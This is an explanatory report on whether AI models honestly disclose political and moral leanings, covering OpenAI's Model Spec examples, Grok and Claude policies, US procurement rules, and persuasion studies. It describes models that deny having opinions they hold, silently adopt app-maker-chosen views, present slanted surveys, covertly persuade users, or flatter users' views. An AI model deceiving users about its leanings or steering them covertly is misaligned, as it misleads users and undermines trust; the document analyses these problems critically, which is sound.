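Affirmative action, the practice of favouring members of disadvantaged groups in areas such as university admissions, is a harder case for the rule. OpenAI lists two acceptable answers to "Do you believe in affirmative action?" In one, the model replies "I don't have any opinions on that" and offers to present various perspectives. In the other, it replies "I believe that it's a complex topic", summarises the arguments on both sides and asks for the user's view.

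"I don't have any opinions on that" is a claim about the model that OpenAI could test. But OpenAI wrote the sentence as an example for all its models, including ones it hadn't yet trained. A model that learns the sentence from this example will say it whether or not the model leans to one side. The denial may satisfy the truth norm by luck, but it fails the knowledge norm. It also fails Lackey's version of the reasonable-belief norm, because the model doesn't base the denial on evidence about itself.

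The denial probably doesn't break OpenAI's own rule, since a model that can't detect its leaning isn't saying anything intentionally untrue. But if OpenAI's tests showed that a model favoured affirmative action, and OpenAI kept training the model to deny having an opinion, the company would be misleading users.

In an example that goes further, a user asks whether the model prefers the current president or the former one, and OpenAI's approved answer begins "I don't have personal political beliefs and try not to pick sides". OpenAI can vouch for the second half, which describes a policy. The first half denies having beliefs on any political subject, which is hard to reconcile with the rule on slavery, because a model that thinks slavery should be illegal has a view about what the law should be. Most users would probably take "political" to mean matters that parties dispute. Even in that sense,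 the denial would mislead users of a model that reliably favours one party, as GPT-6.1 Sol did in the midterm test.

OpenAI also tells its models not to make confident claims about their own subjective experience "or lack thereof". If having an opinion means holding a conviction and caring about it, "I don't have any opinions" comes very close to a confident claim to lack subjective experience. The two rules fit together more easily if "opinion" means a settled tendency, but then OpenAI needs test results showing that a model has no such tendency before the model can honestly deny having one.

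"I believe that it's a complex topic" is safer, because affirmative action is complex. But the user asked whether the model supports the policy, and the model answered with a belief that hardly anyone disputes. If the model has a leaning, whether it has lied by omission depends on what the user is trying to understand. She can learn about affirmative action from a fair summary without knowing the model's leaning, but she may want to know it to judge whether the summary is fair.

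The two answers also give different impressions of the speaker, since one denies having an opinion and the other claims to hold a belief. A user who asked twice could get both, and OpenAI would count both as correct.

Under a further instruction, a model that does give "a take or opinion" should call it "inherently subjective" and not express uncertainty about it. That suits a matter of taste like anchovy ice cream, but for euthanasia it takes a side in metaethics. A moral realist who can't decide whether euthanasia should be legal believes she is uncertain about a fact, and would deny that her view is inherently subjective.

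### When an app maker chooses the opinion

In another of OpenAI's examples, an app maker has told the model to answer from the point of view of someone who opposes affirmative action. A user asks the same question, "Do you believe in affirmative action?" The right answer is "No", followed by the argument that the policy fights discrimination by discriminating. "I don't have any opinions on that", which was acceptable in the earlier example, now counts as a violation.

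The model has learned nothing about affirmative action that would explain the change. It answers "No" because the app maker told it to, and it would presumably answer "Yes" if the instruction were reversed. The belief norm forbids this answer unless following an instruction counts as believing. Lackey's norm might permit the model to argue against the policy, if the argument is good, but not to answer "No". Similarly, the creationist teacher Stella may teach evolution but may not tell a pupil that she believes it.

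OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. It gives app makers broad freedom to customise its models and warns that some forms of intentional deception break its usage policies. Some uses of that freedom are honest. For example, a debating app could tell its users that the model will oppose whatever they say, so they wouldn't mistake its "No" for a sincere opinion.

Without such a notice, the example is hard to reconcile with two of OpenAI's other rules. One is the rule against lying, which only explicit instructions can override. The app maker told the model to take a point of view, but didn't tell it to hide that somebody else had chosen that view.

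The other is a rule that no user or app maker can override. When an app maker's instructions materially change an answer, the model "must not quietly apply those instructions" in a way that misleads the user, unless the app maker has marked them as confidential. OpenAI's example is an app maker who allows only metric units and a user who asks how far away the sun is in miles. The model has to mention that it can't answer in miles, and giving the distance in kilometres without saying so counts as misleading. If silently changing the units misleads a user, silently changing an opinion seems to mislead them too.

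OpenAI is stricter about its own products. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT. It also says that only explicit instructions can override truthfulness and objectivity, because they keep the change "transparent and legible". In the affirmative action example, the change is transparent to the app maker who wrote the instruction but not to the user who reads the answer.

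This problem doesn't arise when users request a one-sided answer, because they know they are reading advocacy. OpenAI wants its models to cooperate when someone writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind", or asks for an argument that cities should limit buildings to three storeys.

### The imaginary coin

OpenAI also imagines a user who insists that the model pick a side in a debate, because otherwise the user will be punished. The approved answer is "Oh no, I'm flipping an imaginary coin and landing on: YES".

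As a joke, this is honest. The user can see that the "YES" is arbitrary and has no reason to rely on it, so it isn't an assertion about the debate. But the joke does imply that "NO" was equally likely. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, but that doesn't guarantee equal odds, and a model with a leaning may favor one answer. Anyone could check by asking the same question in ten new conversations. If both answers were equally likely, the chance of getting "YES" all ten times would be 1 in 1,024, so that result would be strong evidence that the choice wasn't a fair toss. The user would then have mistaken the model's usual answer for a random one.

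When users press a model to pick a side, OpenAI wants it to remind them that its answer doesn't necessarily reflect "its developer's point of view". The approved coin-flip answer leaves out this reminder. Including it would protect OpenAI from blame for the answer, but wouldn't tell users whether the answer reflects the model's own leaning.

### Who decides which moral questions are settled?

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks whether it would be okay to misgender one person (refer to them as the wrong gender) if that would stop a nuclear war, and demands a "Yes" or "No". OpenAI approves "Yes" and counts "No" as a violation, along with any reply that calls the question complex.

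"Yes" satisfies the norms about as well as a moral claim can. Someone who considers misgendering a serious wrong can still agree that a nuclear war would be far worse. Only a person who thinks misgendering is never permissible has to answer "No". An error theorist would reject both answers if they are moral claims, but she would want to stop the war too. The one-word format does little harm here because there isn't much to add, whereas a one-word answer about euthanasia would leave out almost everything a user needs to know.

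OpenAI treats some questions as settled because they concern violations of fundamental human rights. Outsiders can partly check whether a question meets this standard, since international treaties ban slavery and genocide. But the dispute over euthanasia is also partly about rights. Many opponents think euthanasia violates the right to life, and many supporters think a ban violates a patient's right to decide about her own death. To treat the question as open, OpenAI has to judge that neither side is clearly right, which is a moral judgement.

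Deciding whether an opposing perspective is "valid" also requires a moral judgement. People have defended slavery at length, so disagreement alone can't make a question open. Somebody has to decide that the defenders' arguments are bad. Counting supporters wouldn't help, because slavery had plenty of them in 1700. OpenAI tells its models to give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support", but in a slave-owning society, the level of acceptance would have favoured the slave owners.

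OpenAI's staff make these decisions. Anyone at the company can propose a change to the *Model Spec*, dozens of people have written parts of it, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final text. The company also collects public feedback. OpenAI says it doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's idea of what is good for society, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But OpenAI still makes narrower moral judgments when it lists which questions are settled.

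The company also argues that models often face questions with "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree", and that intelligence alone isn't enough to decide which trade-offs to make. This is a good reason to publish the rules so that the public can criticise them. It also means that the list reflects its writers' values. If a user asks why ChatGPT condemns slavery but takes no position on euthanasia, an honest explanation would mention that OpenAI judged the first question settled and the second open.

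OpenAI's instructions are in tension even on settled questions. A model should clearly state that genocide is wrong, but where there is no moral ambiguity it should also not "offer blanket condemnation or try to persuade the user". OpenAI may mean that the model should give its judgment without lecturing the user. A human rater scoring an answer about genocide would need to know whether this is the intended meaning.

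### xAI's "independent analysis"

The instruction Willison recorded requires Grok to answer from "independent analysis" instead of borrowing a view from Musk or xAI. But analysis may not produce a view to replace theirs.

Suppose a proposed euthanasia law would allow 1,000 patients a year to die, and five of them would have chosen to live if relatives hadn't put pressure on them. Grok could check these figures, compare them with Dutch records and look for safeguards that would protect the five. But to conclude that parliament should pass the law, it would also need a view about how to weigh five unwanted deaths against the wishes of the other 995.

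A realist might reply that careful thought can discover the right way to weigh them. If so, the instruction relies on both realism and Grok's ability to reason well about ethics. Otherwise, Grok must get the weighting from its training or its prompt, and xAI controls both. So an answer could be independent of Musk's posts but still depend on his company's choices. Grok would be claiming more than it knows if it told a user that it had reached its view on euthanasia independently.

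xAI's prompt of February 2026 partly avoids the problem by telling Grok that it follows no single ethical framework. Yet the same prompt tells Grok that it is a humanist. Humanism is a broad outlook rather than one ethical theory, so the two lines don't strictly contradict each other. But it isn't a neutral starting point for euthanasia, on which religious and secular people often disagree, and xAI supplied it.

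### Anthropic's even-handedness

In a November 2025 report on political bias, Anthropic said it wants people across the political spectrum to find Claude fair. It said Claude should avoid unsolicited political opinions, keep its facts accurate, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones and make the best case for most views on request. Claude should also try to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Anthropic tests this mainly by giving Claude matching requests from opposite political sides and comparing the answers.

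Consensus is easier to observe than the validity of a perspective, but someone still has to decide whose agreement counts. The rule against unrequested opinions doesn't determine what Claude should do when a user asks for one.

Anthropic described training Claude to answer in a way that wouldn't let anyone identify it as a conservative or a liberal. A model could do this by having no leaning or by concealing one. Concealing a leaning isn't the same as lying about it, but users couldn't tell from the answers whether the model had one. If Claude says it tries to treat both sides fairly, Anthropic's paired requests provide some evidence for that. They provide much less evidence for "I have no political opinions", since a model with strong opinions could still help both sides equally well.

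### Two principles for the US government

In July 2025, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The official text, the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), defines them roughly as follows:

- **Truth-seeking:** models must be truthful when users ask for "factual information or analysis". They must put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
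- **Ideological neutrality:** models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", which stands for diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user prompts them or can readily find out about them.

The order covers what the government buys, not what companies offer the public. For many questions, its principles sensibly apply to different things. Truth-seeking applies when a model is asked how many people die by euthanasia in the Netherlands, and neutrality discourages a developer from secretly building in a verdict on whether euthanasia should be legal. In its December guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the White House budget office (OMB) gives the example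 of a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, for which it expects truth-seeking to matter more than neutrality.

The order is partly a rule about honesty, because it makes an exception for judgements that users can find out about. A developer may sell the government a model that favours legal euthanasia if users can readily learn of that preference. The order lets companies disclose such judgements by publishing system prompts, specifications or test results, but an official who reads only the model's answer won't see those disclosures.

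The word "analysis" blurs the division. If an official asks a model to analyse whether euthanasia should be legal, truth-seeking applies to the analysis, but a truthful account of the facts may not lead to a conclusion. Other questions bring the two principles into conflict:

| Question | What truth-seeking seems to require | What neutrality seems to require |
|---|---|---|
| Does unconscious bias affect hiring? | The evidence for and against, including its weaknesses | Caution, because the order lists unconscious bias among the concepts of DEI |
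| Did a president's tax cut help the poor? | The best estimate, even if it embarrasses one party | The same estimate, though that party may call it partisan |
| Is it wrong to misgender someone to stop a nuclear war? | "No", if the order is right to treat the opposite answer as a failure of accuracy | No verdict, if neutrality covers every moral question |

The nuclear war question comes from the order itself. To show how DEI harms accuracy, the order cites a model that told a user not to misgender anyone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. That was bad moral advice. If it was also inaccurate, at least some moral claims are true or false, and truth-seeking applies to them as well as to ordinary facts. If moral claims can't be true or false, most people would still reject the model's answer, but it wasn't inaccurate. A strictly neutral model would have declined to take a side, which OpenAI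 counts as a violation.

Training can also bring the two principles into conflict. An experiment by Fulay and colleagues suggests that rewarding a model only for accuracy may still produce a political leaning. To correct the leaning, a developer would have to deliberately adjust the model's political answers, and a critic could call that building in an ideological judgement.

### From principles to contracts

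OMB repeated both principles but left out the reference to DEI. It told agencies to write the principles into new contracts and to ask every supplier for basic documents, such as the model's usage policy and a technical summary. An agency that wants more may ask about the system prompt's instructions for responding when information is incomplete, contradictory or "subject to individual interpretation". That phrase is the closest the guidance comes to a separate category for value-laden questions. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

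Agencies began applying the guidance in 2026. In a May letter, the Department of Energy (2026) said that agencies "must enforce" the principles when they buy language models. In March, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, had already drafted a contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The clause named DEI again and dropped the exception for judgements that users had prompted or could find out about. Read literally, it made no exception even for contractors that openly disclosed the judgements they had built in.

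The March draft also barred a model from refusing to answer because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". If an official asked such a model whether euthanasia should be legal, it might break the clause either by declining to answer, as OpenAI's rules recommend, or by giving a verdict that its developer had trained into it.

GSA published a revised draft in June. According to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), it removed both the ban on refusals and the mention of DEI, but it was stricter in other ways. Contractors would have to "ensure" that models followed the principles, while the March draft had asked only for "commercial efforts". The revised draft also listed training data, system prompts and retrieved sources among the ways ideology might enter a model's answers, so it could cover views a model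 picks up after training as well as those it learned in training.

Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others still objected, and their major concerns included the unbiased AI principles (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA incorporated some of the public comments and went ahead without waiting for formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The new language took effect on 19 October 2026 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). That month, the Pentagon sent its purchasing officials its own guidance on the two principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

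Under the June draft, the government could test a model with its own benchmarks and keep them secret unless it cited bias as grounds for acting against the contractor. Pullin and colleagues note that a contractor that lost its contract for breaking the principles might also have to pay to remove the system. Suppliers would then have a strong reason to work out what officials consider neutral and train their models to match. Officials testing whether a summary of the euthanasia debate is neutral have to rely on the judgement of whoever wrote the benchmark, so a supplier could pass by training its model to share that person's idea of balance.

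## Is it honest for a model to keep its view to itself?

A supplier worried about failing a bias test could train its model never to take sides. OpenAI's default for moral questions such as euthanasia is already close to that. Discussing a question while declining to give one's own view is called reticence, and whether it is honest depends on how the model declines.

### Four ways to avoid giving a view

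Suppose a developer's tests show that its model reliably favours legal euthanasia, and a user asks the model what it thinks. It could avoid telling her in several ways:

- It discusses safeguards and doesn't mention its own view.
- It says, "I'd rather not say."
- It says, "I have no view on that."
- It surveys the debate, but gives the supporters' best arguments and the opponents' weakest.

Silence isn't a lie, because a lie requires a statement, but it can still mislead someone who expects to be told anything important. A user who asked for the model's view will probably notice that she didn't get it, but one who only wanted help with an essay on euthanasia has no reason to suspect that the model's leaning affected its suggestions.

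A model that answers "I'd rather not say" isn't lying. If it has a leaning, it isn't misleading the user either, because the user knows it is withholding something. But the same answer from a model with no leaning would suggest a view that doesn't exist. "Rather" also suggests that the model is declining out of personal preference. "My developer trained me not to take sides on this" would usually be more accurate.

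"I have no view on that" can be a lie, because the model may have one. As with OpenAI's sample denials, though, the deception may be the developer's rather than the model's.

Every sentence in the tilted survey may be true, but the survey misleads in the same way as Mary's remark about Valentino's illness. The user is less likely to notice the tilt than a refusal because she thinks she has heard both sides.

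For Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers gave seven chatbots two political quizzes and repeated the request up to five times when a chatbot refused. Most complied after one or two reminders. Google's Gemini refused throughout, stating that as an AI it had no political beliefs or personal preferences. The refusal was honest, but Google would need evidence for the reason Gemini gave. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, often refused and sometimes picked an answer that it called arbitrary.

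One quiz asked chatbots to rate Democrats and Republicans from 0 to 100, and nearly all of them declined or gave both parties 50. Giving both parties 50 means rating them equally, though it may look like a refusal. Given its record in the midterm test, GPT-6.1 Sol would mislead voters by giving that rating.

### Judges, doctors and teachers

Judges don't announce how they vote, and nobody thinks this makes them dishonest. People know that a judge has political opinions and that her job requires her to keep them out of court. She would be lying only if she said she had none. A teacher can also be open about withholding her view by telling a class, "I'm not going to tell you what I think about euthanasia, because I want you to work it out."

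These professions also limit what their members may keep private. A judge has to step aside if her brother is a party to the case. In Belgium, a doctor who refuses to perform euthanasia has to tell the patient and explain why, because the doctor's opinion now affects the patient's care.

The comparison between a judge and a model fails in several places. People assume that a judge has opinions, but they don't know whether a model has any, so they may take its silence as a sign of neutrality. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) describes research suggesting that people see chatbots as less biased and less intent on persuading them than human sources, and so resist opposing views less when they come from a chatbot.

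Professionals also differ from one another, so a patient can get a different view from another doctor, and the private leanings of thousands of teachers partly cancel out. A model with a leaning brings it to every conversation. Judges publish their reasons, so outsiders can compare rulings, but a user normally sees only her own conversation and can't tell whether the model treated her opponents' questions the same way.

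Finally, the developer decides which questions the model will keep its views on to itself, and the developer may have an interest in how those questions are answered. If a user asks whether governments should regulate AI companies more strictly, the model can't pass the question to someone with nothing at stake.

### One speaker with millions of listeners

The main argument for keeping quiet is that one model's opinion can influence a great many people. If five million voters asked the same model about a euthanasia referendum, and its opinion changed one vote in every hundred, 50,000 votes would shift in the same direction.

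Models instructed to persuade can change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. The most persuasive version of GPT-4o moved opinions by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. A month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

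The models persuaded people mainly with facts, or what looked like facts. Telling them to use information and evidence raised the average persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. But when the researchers told the most persuasive version of GPT-4o to use information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. A user can therefore feel that evidence has convinced her when much of it is wrong.

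Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how well newer models and people persuade, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues and prepared for them. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the models moved them 4.6 points more. The advantage disappeared when the researchers made a model write as briefly and slowly as a person. Unrestricted models averaged 294 words per reply and the debaters 54, so a user has far more claims to check when talking to a model than to a person.

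*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a similar effect on voters. In an experiment with more than 2,000 participants, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. The participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, so the effect in a real campaign might be different (Nature Asia, 2025).

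A field experiment suggests that hidden persuasion in everyday use is much weaker. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot they had built. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's opinion of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Opinions in that group moved by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 0.36, roughly ten times as much.

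The hidden version had little chance to work, since 40% of the people in that group never encountered the subject. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. Their result is more reassuring about a company that wants to slip opinions into unrelated conversations than about a user who asks what a model thinks of euthanasia, because she has raised the subject herself.

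Models also influence people without being told to persuade them. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, asked 4,088 Americans to discuss policy proposals with one of six models or, in a control group, to chat about travel. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Average opinion tended to move in the same direction as in earlier deliberative polls, in which citizens read balanced material, debate it and question experts. The polls had also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but the models didn't.

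So a model that never states a view will still change people's minds, sometimes for the better. None of these experiments compared a model that gives its opinion with an otherwise identical model that withholds it, which is the comparison a developer needs. Landes and colleagues found that moral advice without reasons was as persuasive as advice with good reasons, which suggests that even a bare "Yes" could influence people.

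### Influence that users don't notice

Research on writing assistants shows how a slanted selection of arguments can influence people. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text favouring one side. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, these people were twice as likely as those without an assistant to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held its opinion.

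*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* found similar effects in two experiments with 2,582 people, on subjects including the death penalty. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that participants' views moved almost half a point towards the assistant's side on a five-point scale. Even the views of people who accepted none of its suggestions moved. About three quarters of users called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the effect.

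*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers part of an explanation. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could judge only the ideas the assistant showed them. Likewise, someone who reads a model's slanted survey of the arguments can weigh each one carefully and never learn which ones the model left out.

Velez and colleagues came close to testing such a survey. They paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave a balanced account or a more favourable one. The favourable account moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. That is less than open persuasion achieved on basic income but about five times the effect of the hidden campaign. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) likewise concludes that chatbots that seem neutral can shift people's budget preferences by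 framing issues in terms of particular values.

A leaning can also affect how a model responds to arguments. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) found that models were more receptive to left-leaning users than to right-leaning ones. A model could refuse to discuss its politics and still concede more easily to one side.

If a hidden leaning has this much effect, it might be better for the model to state it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most economists reject, such as that rent control works well. ChatGPT argued for the economists' view. Telling people beforehand that ChatGPT was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%, and they argued back more.

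This supports disclosure, with two qualifications. The warning also protected mistaken beliefs, since ChatGPT was arguing for the expert consensus. And the people warned learned that the model favoured their opponents, whereas someone who learns that a model shares her politics might trust it more. The failed warnings about writing assistants suggest that the effect of disclosure also depends on the setting. A user in a conversation can see that she is arguing with someone, but a suggestion that completes her own sentence may feel like her own thought.

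### What silence leaves in place

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that taking no position implicitly favours the stronger side. A model that gives no opinion on euthanasia does nothing to change the law, whether the country bans the practice or, like the Netherlands, allows it. Its reticence therefore helps whichever law already exists, so neither supporters nor opponents of euthanasia gain an advantage everywhere.

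The objection is stronger against a model that refuses to discuss the subject. Campaigners for change usually need to explain their case to people who haven't heard it, and a refusal takes away one way to do so. A model that sets out their arguments without giving a verdict doesn't have that effect. But even a factual reply can favour the present arrangement. Fisher and colleagues imagine a user who asks what share of a budget should go to schools. The model answers that the current share is 30%, and the user may take this as approval of the figure.

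A model that surveys opinions must also choose which ones to include. A summary of the euthanasia debate could quote doctors, bishops, disability campaigners and bereaved families. If it presents only religious objections, a secular reader may conclude she has no reason to worry about legalisation, though many disability campaigners oppose it on non-religious grounds. Hewitt and colleagues admit that even the experts who prepare material for deliberative polls can't choose it from a "view from nowhere".

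Fisher and colleagues suggest presenting all "reasonable" viewpoints, an idea they take from the philosopher John Rawls, who left the word vague. Including too few viewpoints will be unfair to someone, while including too many will overwhelm the reader or give weak positions credibility they don't deserve. Fisher and colleagues thought questions about universal human rights called for a direct answer, but when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on such questions, it presented several viewpoints 69% of the time.

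### Does the impossibility of neutrality matter?

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. Besides the point about inaction, they give several reasons why no model can fully achieve it:

- Neutrality itself promotes certain values, such as tolerance and civility.
- The middle ground between left and right is also a political position.
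- Nobody can confirm that a model is neutral, because the consequences of its answers are uncertain and its makers' intentions are hard to know.
- Training text and human raters introduce bias. Since models choose words partly at random, a particular answer can also be slanted even if the average isn't.

They still think developers should try to approximate neutrality, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that it can be a matter of degree. They propose eight ways to do this, including refusing to answer, presenting all reasonable views, labelling biased answers and encouraging competition between models with different leanings.

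One answer about euthanasia can be more neutral than another even if no answer would be perfectly neutral. For example, a summary that opponents of euthanasia recognise as fair is more neutral towards them than one that misstates their main argument. People can compare the two without a perfect summary to measure them against, just as they could tell which of two rooms was hotter long before anyone had defined absolute zero.

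The comparison with temperature breaks down when different kinds of neutrality conflict. One of the eight proposals is to give everyone the same answer, and another is to reflect each user's own outlook. A model can't do both when a Catholic and an atheist ask about euthanasia. A developer that calls its model neutral therefore has to explain which kind of neutrality it means.

A model can favour tolerance and still treat supporters and opponents of euthanasia alike, because people on both sides can accept tolerance. Tolerance isn't neutral, however, between people who accept it and people who want to silence their opponents.

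The impossibility argument is a good reason for a model not to tell users "I'm neutral", but not a reason to stop correcting biases that people can identify. A model could say, "These are the arguments that each side relies on most", which a user can check by reading what the two sides have written.

### What users say they want

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when an earlier survey asked how they would instruct a model to behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other trait exceeded 23%.

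People meant different things by honesty. Many asked for facts. Some wanted to hear from "all sides" and make up their own minds, while others wanted expert consensus, peer-reviewed science or truths that might be unpopular. A survey of the euthanasia debate would satisfy someone who wants all sides, but it might seem evasive to someone who wants unpopular truths.

Some participants wanted models to label their answers. One wanted a model to state, when it couldn't find definite facts, that its answer "is not a fact or is controversial or just an opinion". That request would allow a model to give an opinion if it labelled the opinion as one.

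Others didn't want a model to influence them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that 18% of participants objected to a model that was biased or pushed its users towards a position, with one asking it to "leave the decision to the human". The true share may be higher, because participants wrote whatever came to mind and weren't asked directly about influence. All of them were English-speaking crowdworkers, and the two people who categorized a sample of the answers agreed only moderately.

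People may not choose what they say they want. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites research in which people preferred more neutral answers. But *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) found that agreement with users' opinions is central to which chatbot they prefer. Training on users' choices could therefore reward flattery even if most users would ask for impartiality.

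When a model keeps its opinion to itself, people who don't want to be influenced get only part of what they asked for. They avoid hearing its verdict on euthanasia, for example, but they also need to know about any leaning that affects which arguments it shows them.

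## How could a specification separate reporting from endorsing?

A developer that wants its model to disclose a leaning needs a rule that applies to individual sentences, because a single answer about euthanasia may contain a point of law, a summary of Catholic teaching and a recommendation. The rule below, which is this report's own synthesis and not any company's policy, sorts sentences into four kinds and sets a standard for each.

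| Kind | Example | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | "Doctors in Belgium may lawfully perform euthanasia under set conditions." | It is true, and the model has good evidence for it. |
| Report | "The Catholic Church teaches that euthanasia is always wrong." | The person or group named really holds the view, and the model has good evidence that they do. |
| Conditional | "If the law must never let doctors kill patients, euthanasia should be illegal." | The conclusion follows from the part after "if". |
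| Endorsement | "Euthanasia should be legal." | The model takes this side consistently, and the answer discloses where the view comes from. |

The standard for facts and reports combines Weiner's truth norm with the proposal by Evans and colleagues to penalise only negligent falsehoods. A model that repeats a rare error from a good source has said something untrue but hasn't been careless. The standard for conditionals follows Lutz, who accepts that such claims can be true even if there are no moral facts. A rater can check whether the conclusion follows without having a view about euthanasia.

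The standard for endorsements takes its consistency requirement from Ren and colleagues' definition of a model's belief. It also requires disclosure because, as Benton points out, a second-hand opinion can mislead people about whose opinion it is. The standard leaves out truth because raters asked to judge it would reward the answers they agreed with. Disclosure adds little when informed people agree. For example, a model that condemns slavery needn't explain that it learned to do so in training, since almost any adviser would give the same answer.

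A specification also has to establish who can override the rule. OpenAI (2025) ranks its instructions from root rules, which nobody can override, down to guidelines, which users can override implicitly. With such a ranking, a developer could make endorsement optional while still requiring disclosure. An app maker could then have the model oppose euthanasia, but couldn't hide from users that it had chosen the model's position.

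### A reply that meets the standards

Suppose a user asks, "Do you think euthanasia should be legal?" Suppose also that the developer has already asked the model this question in 400 wordings, without web search or a system prompt, and that the model favoured legalisation in 372 of them (93%). The left-hand column of the table, read from top to bottom, is a full reply.

| Sentence | Kind | Check |
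|---|---|---|
| "Doctors in the Netherlands and Belgium may lawfully perform euthanasia under set conditions." | Fact | The laws of both countries confirm it. |
| "The philosopher Peter Singer argues that patients should be able to choose it." | Report | Singer's published work confirms it. |
| "The Catholic Church teaches that it is always wrong." | Report | The Church's published teaching confirms it. |
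| "Many disability campaigners also oppose it, because they fear that some patients would feel pressured to die." | Report | It passes if the model has evidence of such campaigners and can name some on request. |
| "If you think a patient's free choice should settle the matter, and safeguards can ensure that the choice is free, you should support legalisation." | Conditional | The conclusion follows, but only with both parts of the condition. The part about safeguards is a factual question that the user can look into. |
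| "If you think the law must never let a doctor kill a patient, you should oppose legalisation however good the safeguards are." | Conditional | The conclusion follows. |
| "I lean towards legalisation." | Endorsement | The model took this side in 93% of wordings, and the next sentence discloses the source. |
| "My developer found this leaning in 93% of its test questions with web search turned off, so it comes from my training and not from anything I've just read." | Fact | The developer's records confirm the figure, and the model had nothing to read during the tests. |

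A small change could make one of the conditionals fail. "If you think killing is always wrong, you should oppose legalisation" sounds just as reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A person can think something wrong and still want the law to allow it, as many people do with adultery.

Another model might need to end its answer differently. If its answers changed with the wording of the question, it could say, "I don't have a settled view on this." If its developer had trained it not to recommend a side, it could say so, but it would still have to disclose any leaning that affected its choice of arguments.

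The developer has to test the model before choosing between these endings. Pradhan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B each reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies about public policy. When forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the questions and Sonnet on only 4%. A user told "I don't take sides" would therefore miss much more about Muse than about Sonnet.

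### A reply that steers without endorsing

A model can also push a user towards legalisation without ever recommending it:

> Belgium lets doctors release patients from unbearable suffering. Supporters point out that this respects patients' choices. The Catholic Church insists on denying them this mercy. If you care about suffering, you should support legalisation.

The reply seems to contain a fact, two reports and a conditional. A rater who searched it for "I think" would find nothing wrong.

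The sentence about Belgium is accurate, but a reader new to the subject wouldn't learn from it that the doctor ends the patient's life. "Belgium lets doctors end the lives of patients who ask to die, under set conditions" would be more informative, and both sides could accept the wording.

The verb "point out" is a hidden endorsement, because people can point out only what is true. Using "argue" instead would make the sentence a report again. The sentence about the Church fails as a report because the Church doesn't regard euthanasia as a mercy. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says a model should describe each side's views in ways that side would recognise and support, which is a good test here. The conditional fails because someone can care about suffering and want better palliative care instead of euthanasia.

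Some evaluators already check for faulty wording. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), a comparison of two online encyclopedias, used language models to judge articles by an eight-part definition of neutrality. The definition rules out judgemental language and contested claims stated as facts.

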